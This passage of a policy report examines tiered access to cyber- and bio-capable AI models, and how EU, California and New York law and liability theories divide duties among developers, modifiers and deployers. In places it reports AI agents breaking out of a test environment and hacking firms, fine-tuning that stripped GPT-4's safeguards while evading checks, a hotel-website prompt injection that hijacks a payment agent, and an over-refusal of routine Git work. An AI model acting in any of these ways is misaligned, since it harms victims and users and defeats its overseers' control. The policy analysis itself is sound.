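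In cybersecurity, differential access aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers, a more ambitious goal than keeping out bad customers. Developers would distribute weaker abilities widely, manage access to stronger ones and limit the strongest to a few defenders. But the most important defenders may not be the safest customers. A small hospital badly needs protection but may be unable to keep its account secure, so a developer might do better to give access to the security firm that protects the hospital.

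Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) also endorses limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses as one measure against misuse, and suggests restricting users who often trigger safety monitors.

### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic first released Mythos to selected partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as differential access. Anthropic chose the first partners itself, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three access tiers, and Glasswing members are moving to the highest (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

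The following month Anthropic released Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Organisations working in cyber defence or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Outside the restricted subjects, the two versions perform almost identically. On a test of scientific research tasks reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The company attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards.

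The tiers for security work differ in what they allow and in who may apply, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Limit on approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations; one person for an individual approval |
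| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits a flaw | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work. Individuals also show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their registration details. Red Team Access also requires evidence that the applicant is qualified. A testing firm can cite a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw, and a company's internal team can submit security certificates or an edited test report. The internal team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Specialized Access requires proof of permission to test critical systems, and Anthropic reviews each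 application with the US government.

Evidence of an applicant's purpose is much weaker than evidence of its identity or qualifications. An accreditation body will confirm that a firm is accredited, but the promise to attack only systems whose owners have agreed comes from the applicant. Anthropic also lets applicants vouch for many of their own security controls, including background checks on staff. It partly compensates by prohibiting certain acts in every tier, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, and by requiring most members to let it retain their data.

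### OpenAI's programmes and restrictions by country

OpenAI runs similar programmes. It says applicants for its trusted access for biology research need a verifiable identity and affiliation, the authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Comparing purpose with mission helps show whether a request is plausible. For example, a software company asking about flu viruses would have to justify its request more than a vaccine institute would. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions with service agreements a less restricted version of its services, after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. For cybersecurity, OpenAI relies on identity verification, policy enforcement and programmes for trusted users, according to SoftwareReviews' consultancy page *GPT-5.5-Cyber*.

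Developers also refuse customers because of where they are or who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to subsidiaries, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by companies from places where it does not offer its models, such as China. Checking a subsidiary's name and address would not reveal this, so the developer has to look into ownership. The ownership threshold can also be evaded, since an investor with 49% may still control a company.

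Anthropic uses broader grounds for its restricted cyber tiers. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risk that a customer might divert the capabilities or be compelled to give access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These grounds are similar to those an export licensing officer uses, but a private company applies them and can refuse applicants without proving anything about them.

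### How DNA sellers check orders and customers

Companies that make DNA to order have been combining checks for longer. A customer sends the seller a genetic sequence, and the seller's software compares it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The seller also checks the customer's identity and whether they belong to a genuine institution. US government guidance has recommended both checks since 2010. If the sequence matches a dangerous one, staff ask what the customer wants it for before deciding whether to make it. A virology institute with a good explanation may receive DNA that the seller would refuse to send to a private house.

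Checking the customer and checking the sequence each make up for a weakness in the other. Many harmless orders resemble parts of a pathogen, so the sequence alone cannot show whether an order is dangerous, and a respectable customer can still place an alarming order. Even with both checks, a buyer can split a dangerous sequence among several sellers. Comparison with known sequences also misses new designs, as Feldman and colleagues note, and AI tools that design proteins may widen that gap.

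An AI developer has a harder task than a DNA seller, which has the whole order before it makes anything, can take days to ask questions and needs a delivery address. A chatbot answers within seconds, and no database lists every dangerous question in every possible wording. Anthropic's staff can consider an application for access to Mythos for days or weeks, so the DNA seller's approach suits those applications better than it suits each request a customer makes afterwards.

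### Few attackers among many users

Malicious users are rare, so even an accurate screen will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that a model has a million users, ten of them malicious, and that a screen catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will catch nine malicious users, miss one, and flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 will be malicious. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, checking them all will take about 42 working weeks.

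Tiered access improves these numbers by reducing the number of users the developer has to examine closely. If only 20,000 users apply for a restricted capability and all ten malicious users are among them, the same screen flags 9 malicious users and about 200 innocent ones. About one in 23 flagged users is malicious, and one reviewer could check them all in a week. The improvement lasts only while the safeguards keep the other 980,000 users away from the capability, because an attacker who can bypass them has no reason to apply.

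Developers often publish error rates per request, which can understate the burden on a user. Wybitul cites a filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries. If its errors were independent, someone who made 100 harmless requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.995^100). In reality the errors cluster, so the filter may wrongly refuse a security engineer every day and never refuse someone who asks for recipes.

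These figures matter most when a developer decides how to respond to a flag. Asking 10,000 innocent people for identification is a nuisance, but closing their accounts to stop nine attackers would be indefensible for most kinds of misuse. Feldman and colleagues would let repeated signals trigger a review but require a person to approve any suspension. If the harm could be catastrophic, a temporary block during the review is easier to justify.

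### Resale and borrowed credentials

A deployer that passes the developer's checks could then sell the restricted capability to customers who would have failed them. Anthropic addresses this mainly by approving customers for internal use only. A security firm that wants to use Claude on behalf of clients needs separate approval for each service. In an approved service, the firm's own staff operate the model and review what the client receives. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but it does not yet approve products that let users write their own requests.

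These limits prevent the client from using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who can receive only a patch or a security alert poses much less risk than one who can steer the model. That is plausible, although a patch still shows where a program is weak. A dishonest client could submit someone else's code as its own and use the results to attack anyone who had not installed the patch. The deployer therefore has to check that the client has a right to test the code.

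Borrowed or stolen credentials bypass the identity check, because the person using the account is not the person who was checked. Software often connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Members of Anthropic's lowest tier must replace these keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen on the second day could work for most of a week. From 15 December 2026 the tier will no longer accept such keys and will require login methods that resist phishing. The higher tiers also limit approved users to a named team working on company-controlled devices.

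None of this stops an approved employee from submitting requests on a friend's behalf. Limits on users leave fewer people to investigate if something goes wrong, and monitoring may reveal work that does not fit the employee's job. Feldman and colleagues also propose that providers share lists of customers they have expelled, so that those customers could not move to a competitor. One provider's mistake could then shut a researcher out of every major tool, so the lists would need a quick way to appeal.

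### Researchers and countries left out

Independent researchers may do useful work without an employer to vouch for them. Feldman and colleagues reply that few people outside institutions need tools that can design pandemic agents, and that an institution could sponsor those who do. The sponsor would vet the researcher and lose standing if the researcher misused the tool. They also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, but this inference is weak because a university has little to gain from sponsoring a stranger and may refuse an honest one.

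The reply also fits biology better than cybersecurity, where individuals working alone find many software flaws. Anthropic accepts these individuals for Defense Access and aims to decide on applications within two days, but it only lets organisations in the higher tiers use its models to write exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify if it has been registered for a year and has two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent client work, so a talented newcomer would have to join a firm or wait.

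The barriers can also block people who have no interest in restricted work. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) is a programmer's account of Claude Code refusing to help him look for useful patterns in new settings for Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Verification can help such a person only if it is quick enough to be worth the trouble.

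Access is unequal between countries too. A certificate that is common in the United States may not exist in Kenya, so a rule that requires it would exclude qualified Kenyan scientists. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve such scientists individually. Anthropic has already extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and promises in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that later expansions will also reach beyond the United States.

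Approving customers individually cannot help an honest firm whose government might force it to hand over access. Anthropic has a reasonable ground for refusing that firm, but the firm cannot remove the risk, and its networks still need protection. Giving it finished patches would partly solve the problem if the developer trusts the company that supplies them. US officials also help review every organisation that seeks the highest tier, so a foreign power company's access may depend partly on its country's relations with Washington.

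### Which party can run which check

No single party in the supply chain can check identity, qualification and purpose equally well:

| Party | Who the customer is | Whether the customer is qualified | What the customer will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Can verify large buyers and their owners | Usually has little basis to judge | Sees how much computing power a customer uses, but often not why |
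| Developer of a hosted model | Can verify its direct customers | Can ask for certificates and accreditation | Can compare requests with the declared purpose |
| Deployer, or modifier that serves its own customers | Can verify its own users | May know the industry and its normal credentials | Can see users' files and conduct within its product |
| University or employer | Knows its own staff | Best placed to judge training and role | Can approve a project, but may not see the requests |
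| Publisher of an open-weight model | Can ask people who download from its own site | Can ask the same people for proof | Cannot see later use or who receives copies |

Governments support most of these checks by issuing passports and certificates and publishing lists of forbidden customers. They may also have intelligence about a customer's purpose that no company could obtain.

Suppose a flu researcher at a hospital in Lisbon uses an AI laboratory assistant that a Portuguese company has built on a hosted model. The hospital knows she is a virologist and has approved her project. The company knows her account belongs to the hospital. The model's developer, which runs the safety filter, may see only an unexplained question about viral proteins. The company could pass on what the hospital knows by attaching a confirmation to each request that the user has passed a particular check, without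 naming her. The developer could then answer her question and refuse the same question from an unverified user. It would have to trust both the hospital and the company, and be able to learn her identity from them if her later requests no longer fitted the project.

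## How AI laws divide duties among developers, modifiers and deployers

In the Lisbon example, the hospital, the company that built the assistant and the model's developer would share information about the researcher only because they had agreed to. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, imposes legal duties on companies in these positions. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for "systems", the Act's term for the products that companies build on those models.

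The Act calls a developer that puts a model on the EU market the model's "provider". The Portuguese company that sells the laboratory assistant is also a provider, but of a system. The hospital is the "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system in its work. Someone who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer, so they have none of a deployer's duties.

### What model providers must do

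Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how to integrate it into a product.

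Article 53 requires developers to give information to the companies closer to the user, but does not require those companies to give information back. The Portuguese company would learn about the model's limits, but it would not have to tell the developer who its own customers are. The information it receives may also lack detail. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that a developer could report good results on a wide range of tasks and add only general warnings, and that the Act gives the recipient few ways to demand more. However, Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the Commission has opened a complaints channel for companies that think a model's developer has not met its duties.

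Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced models, so they could seriously damage public health, safety or society across the EU. Their providers must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, providers that follow it must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

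The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It can argue that the model is less capable than presumed, but it must supply the evidence. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the danger, because the European Commission (2025) treats safeguards as managing a risk that the model still poses. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power if it is equally capable. This makes the threshold less rigid than the one in ECCN 4E091, although the Commission has to discover such a model before it can designate it.

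A provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The developer of a very capable open-weight model therefore has duties under EU law but usually none under US export law, which generally exempts published weights.

### When a modifier takes over the duties

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could become the provider of a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as went into the original. The AI Diffusion Rule set an equivalent threshold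 of 25% of the new total, which is the share a modifier supplies by adding a third of the original amount.

The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only those changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also meet the Article 55 duties for the modified model. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

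A fixed threshold applies if the modifier does not know how much computing power the original model used and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, this threshold is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the original used 6 × 10^25 operations and the modifier adds 5 × 10^24. A modifier that knows the original figure is below its threshold of 2 × 10^25, but one that cannot estimate it exceeds the fixed threshold and becomes a provider. A modifier can therefore take on a duty because it lacks information, whereas a lack of knowledge usually prevents a duty from arising under a catch-all clause.

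Article 25 deals with systems instead of models and matters mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose. Under a 2026 amendment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, the original provider must then supply technical documents, explain known weaknesses and give some access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers should not adapt its system for a high-risk use.

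### One model in the hands of three companies

Suppose a US developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. A company in Lyon uses 6 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth as many, to fine-tune the model into an office assistant. The one-third threshold is more than 300 times what the Lyon company used, so the company does not become a model provider. It is the provider of a system, and its contracts and instructions rule out any use in hiring.

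A hotel chain buys the assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants. This changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so Article 25 makes the chain the provider. The chain then has to manage the system's risks and ensure that the system is accurate and secure. The Lyon company does not have to help, because it clearly excluded this use.

The Lyon company would have had the provider's duties from the start if it had advertised its assistant for any office task. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. A company can therefore shift a duty to its customers by describing its product more narrowly. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, a bare disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials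 indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

Suppose the Lyon company instead uses the same 6 × 10^22 operations to train away the model's refusals and teach it to write code that exploits software flaws. The resulting model would be much more dangerous than an office assistant, but the training would be just as far below the one-third threshold, and writing attack code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The company would probably have no duty under Article 55 to test the model.

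The Commission could argue that the company had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But the Commission's FAQ says that most fine-tuning will not give the modifier a provider's duties, and a company would reasonably rely on that. The responsibility would stay with the US developer, which could easily have foreseen that someone would remove the refusals. The developer could not have prevented their removal after publishing the weights, so it would have had to deal with the risk before release.

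### What deployers must do

The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty depends on what the deployer has learned, so it is closer to export control than most of the Act's duties are.

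Other duties apply to particular uses, whether or not the system is high-risk. For example, a deployer must disclose deepfakes, and a shop must tell customers if it uses cameras to read their emotions.

Gardhouse and colleagues, who write about AI agents, find that these duties cover only narrow kinds of misuse. Suppose a travel company gives an agent access to its email and payment accounts, and a criminal hides instructions on a hotel's website that cause the agent to send money elsewhere. The travel company decided how much the agent could spend without approval, so it could have limited the loss. But booking travel is not a high-risk use, and the Act does not require the company to anticipate that someone might hijack its agent. Other laws, such as data protection laws, may still require precautions.

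They still think that model providers have far more influence over misuse in general, because providers decide when to release a capability and who receives it. But once a company has access, those decisions do not control which tools it connects to the model or what it lets the resulting agent do. The deployer is often best placed to prevent harm at that stage, but the Act requires little of deployers.

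### What is in force in December 2026

The Act's rules for models now apply, but most of its rules for high-risk systems do not yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a July 2026 law postponed the high-risk rules because companies were still waiting for technical standards and guidance.

| Party | Main duties | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
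| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Enforceable, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The same |
| Provider of a high-risk system, including a company that takes over the role under Article 25 | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products |
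| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following instructions, oversight, monitoring and logs | The same later dates |
| Deployer of certain other systems | Disclosing deepfakes and emotion recognition | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Any provider or deployer | Avoiding prohibited practices | In force; a ban on AI-made child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images began on 2 December 2026 |

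Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also demand access to a model or order its withdrawal. According to the Commission's help page for the AI Act, its AI Office, which supervises model providers, prefers to start with technical discussions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

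In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. An EU lawmaker complained that Europe had learned of this from a company blog post. In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

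A developer counts as a model provider only if it places a model on the EU market, so a laboratory testing an unreleased model may not qualify. However, the Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A test in which an agent stole Europeans' personal data might meet the second condition. The case would be much weaker if the agent damaged only an American company's servers.

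National authorities will do much of the enforcement against deployers, and many were not ready. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train "frontier" models, which the law firm ZwillGen describes as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million:

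- A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it.
- Before releasing a new frontier model, any frontier developer must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add a summary of its risk assessment.
- Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.
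- A large developer must regularly send the office a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework, and the law sets no safety standard that a model has to meet. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for breaking the law, including by not following its framework. SB 53 also omits two requirements of the vetoed S.B. 1047, that developers undergo annual outside audits and that they be able to shut a model down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source work.

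SB 53 gives no duties to a company that only builds a product on a frontier model. It also doesn't cover ordinary modifiers, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a small firm in San Diego sells an agent built on a hosted model, and the firm has logs showing that the agent broke into a customer's supplier. SB 53 doesn't require the firm to report the break-in, and the developer may have a duty to report it but lack the evidence.

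Even the developer might not have to report this intrusion. SB 53's definition of a critical incident covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent quietly copying a company's files would not clearly meet either condition.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 mainly as a way of gathering evidence. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies then check what developers claim. The law draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out this approach. Singer and colleagues argue that the approach's success depends on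 choices California is still making, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to increase the number of people who can test developers' claims. Without such people, California would have to take most of the published frameworks on trust.

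New York's RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the bill the legislature passed required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53.

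New York's amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish their safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours after establishing that an incident has occurred to report it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Like California, New York places no duties on deployers or ordinary modifiers. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Singer and colleagues.

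### Federal testing

Testing before release remains voluntary at the federal level under the executive order of 2 June 2026. CAISI, a Commerce Department centre, tests models for dangerous abilities. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

A developer can decline to take part without breaking the order, though Kessler's warning to Congress gives it a strong reason to accept. The order concerns the developer and the period before release. Government testers can test likely modifications, but they cannot test what a particular company will build on the model a year later.

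### How modifiers can raise the risk

EU and state law both require little of a modifier that uses a small amount of computing power. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains why such a modifier can still matter. The paper's term for a modifier, "downstream developer", includes anyone who connects another company's model to new tools, so it covers many companies that build products.

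One danger is that the modifier removes the model's safeguards. Research has found that fine-tuning can do this cheaply while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions while evading the company's checks on training data and outputs. Another study found that safeguards can weaken even when the modifier trains on harmless, widely used data, so a modifier may weaken them without knowing it.

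The other danger is that the modifier makes the model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study which found that most techniques for improving finished models raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could therefore perform on some tests like one trained with 2 × 10^25, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The modifier might have added less than 4 × 10^22 operations, far below the one-third threshold of about 1.3 × 10^24. A higher score on one test does not make the whole model equivalent, but the example shows that the one-third rule is a poor measure of new abilities.

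Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification caused real harm. This may be because investigators and journalists rarely establish whether anyone had altered the model, or because the danger was still small in early 2025.

One of three possible responses is for governments to regulate modifiers directly, which would let a regulator act against a dangerous modification. But modifiers range from students to multinationals, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them altered versions of others. Small firms would find compliance costly, and many would not know enough about the original model to judge the risk.

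Governments could instead make the original developer guard against harmful modifications. It might have to test what fine-tuning can do, screen customers who want to fine-tune, or leave a safety margin for likely changes. Many developers already do some of this, and the regulator would only have to supervise a few large companies. But the developer might respond by banning useful modifications, and it cannot foresee every harmful one. Many of these measures are also impractical for open-weight models.

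The third option is to rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance. This is the least burdensome option, but careless modifiers may ignore the guidance, and a court usually acts only after someone has suffered harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both original developers and modifiers now, and duties on original developers whenever governments regulate their models. They would regulate modifiers later, if harm continued and a narrow rule could address it. This order makes sense for hosted models, where the original developer can monitor and stop fine-tuning. But it leaves modifiers of open-weight models unregulated, even though original developers have the least control over how those models are modified.

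Their sketch of a later rule depends partly on what the modifier knows. It would cover modifiers that had intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards. It would also cover those with other reasons to believe that their changes could have created an unacceptable risk, for instance because the original developer had warned against them. These modifiers would have to register with the authorities and show either that they had not raised the risk too far or that they had brought it under control.

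### Duties by status and duties by knowledge

EU and state AI laws mostly assign duties by status, such as having trained a model above a certain size or having sold a system for hiring. A catch-all clause assigns a duty to a supplier because of what it knows about a particular use. The two approaches give very different results in the same situation:

| Situation | EU and state AI laws | Export catch-all clause |
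|---|---|---|
| A large developer has no suspicious customers | It must test its model or publish its safety practices | No duty |
| A small US firm fine-tunes a model for a foreign missile laboratory and knows the purpose | Usually no duty | It needs a licence |
| A hobbyist removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, with no recipient in mind | Usually no duty | No duty |
| A model breaks into another company's network during a test | The developer may have to report it | No duty, because nobody has supplied anything for a forbidden use |
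| A company learns that a domestic customer is using its product to attack a hospital | Usually no duty | No duty, because there is no export |

Duties based on status, such as being a model's developer, apply before anyone intends harm. A developer cannot avoid testing its model by refusing to learn about its customers, and a regulator can establish its status from training records and accounts without proving what its staff knew. These laws can also cover accidents, which may involve no malicious user.

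The main weakness of these laws is that a company's duties depend little on what it knows. The small firm that helps the missile laboratory is the kind of supplier that export control was designed to catch, but it does too little training to count as a model provider. The AI Act also excludes systems that are exclusively for military use, so it leaves this case to other laws. The fifth case is similar, because learning about the attack does not change the company's status. Criminal law may punish the company if it knowingly continues to help, but AI law does not require it to cut the customer off or warn anyone.

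A catch-all clause covers a small firm however little computing power it uses. But it gives a large developer no reason to test its model or protect the weights until someone discovers a forbidden use, and by then the customer may already have what it needs.

The EU's new ban on AI-made intimate images combines the two approaches. It prohibits companies from supplying a system for the purpose of making such images, and deployers from using one for that purpose. It also prohibits supplying a system without reasonable safeguards against such use, so a provider cannot excuse itself by claiming that it did not know what its customers wanted. This works because the forbidden output is fairly easy to recognise. Such a rule would be much harder to write for cyberattacks, since a defender and an attacker may ask for the same code.

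The rule that Williams and colleagues sketch for modifiers would cover someone who deliberately removes safeguards, even if they use very little computing power. But a modifier could stay outside the rule by not testing its model, because it would then have less reason to believe that it had created a danger. The original developer could reduce this problem by telling modifiers which changes are dangerous, much as BIS warns exporters about suspect customers. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to publish the warning, and people who want to make the model more dangerous could read it too.

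## Who should bear which duty: the arguments tested

Export controls and AI laws reflect different views of what makes a party responsible for preventing harm. The duty could belong to the party that knows what someone is using a model for, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, or the party that creates a dangerous capability and profits from it.

### The party that knows the use

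The argument from knowledge starts from the premise that a general-purpose model is dangerous only in some uses. This is true of most of what a model can do, such as translation and programming. It is less true of the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. A developer that offers such help to the public can't tell which user will misuse it, but can be fairly sure that somebody will. A supporter of the argument could reply that this is also a kind of knowledge, but then the developer would have a duty before any suspicious customer appeared, which goes well beyond a catch-all clause.

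The argument also assumes that the party closest to the use knows most about it. BSA, a software industry group, points out that a developer can describe how it designed and trained a model but generally cannot see how other companies customise and use it. But the closest party may be the wrongdoer. A front company knows how it plans to use the model but will lie to the deployer, while the developer may notice a pattern across several deployers. The best reply is that each party should be responsible for what it can see and should pass on warnings. BSA's point is still a good reason not to expect a developer to learn how every hospital uses its model.

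Finally, the argument assumes that a party's duty to act depends on whether it knows of a problem. This rewards suppliers for not finding out, so export rules add a duty to ask about red flags. A supplier knows of no problem with customers who have raised no suspicion, so a wider duty to check them too has to be justified on the grounds that asking is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

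### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that liability should fall on the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, called this party the cheapest cost avoider. A court would only have to choose the party most likely to work out which precaution was right, without deciding that question itself.

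The underlying premise is that the law should minimise the combined cost of harm and precautions. One objection is that the victim may be the party who can avoid the harm most cheaply. A hospital might be able to block an attack by installing a free software update, but it seems wrong to excuse a company that knowingly helped the attacker. The law can meet this objection by separating precautions from compensation, for example by requiring the hospital to install updates without making it bear the whole loss.

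Another premise is that courts or legislators can identify the cheapest avoider. Sometimes this is easy. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) discusses a securities firm that uses a generic AI model and breaks the law. The firm is a much better candidate than the model's developer because it knows its clients and the rules of its trade.

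It is harder when the answer depends on the size of the harm. Suppose that a deployer can check its customers for $100,000 a year, which prevents 70% of the expected harm. The developer can run a filter that prevents 80% but costs $400,000, including the nuisance to honest users. If the two precautions work independently, the total yearly costs are:

| Who takes precautions | Total cost if the expected harm is $1 million | Total cost if the expected harm is $10 million |
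|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1 million | $10 million |
| Deployer only | $400,000 | $3.1 million |
| Developer only | $600,000 | $2.4 million |
| Both | $560,000 | $1.1 million |

For the smaller harm, the deployer should act alone. For the larger one, it is cheapest for both to act, though the developer would be the better choice if only one could. Legislators could therefore look for the party that can take each precaution most cheaply, instead of one party to answer for the whole harm.

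The argument also holds only if the party given the duty responds to it. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use an economic model to compare liability for AI developers with liability for the operators who use their systems. They find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. Someone who anonymously publishes an altered model is unlikely to respond to liability, so in that case the duty has to go to a party that will, even if its precautions cost more.

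### The party that creates the capability and profits from it

Chipmakers, cloud providers and, after release, modifiers all contribute to the danger a model poses, along with its developer. Other developers may also already offer the same capability. Still, only the model's developer decides how to train it, how to test it and whether to publish its weights. This is a strong argument for assigning safety duties to the developer if the model can do something dangerous that no available model can, and a much weaker one otherwise.

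Another premise is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm. In *Powell v. Fall*, an English case from 1880, the judge said that if the earnings from a dangerous machine would not pay for the damage, the machine "ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that this rule works badly when most of the benefits go to other people. Suppose a feature that answers questions about safe doses of medicine earns its developer $1 million, brings others $10 million of benefits and causes $3 million of harm. Society gains $8 million overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $2 million and remove the feature.

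Supporters of strict liability, which does not depend on fault, reply that the government could subsidise developers for the benefits they give away. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change the decision about this feature, since the developer would still save $2 million by removing it. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, which would be very hard to administer. Profit is also a poor guide to responsibility when a developer gives its model's weights away.

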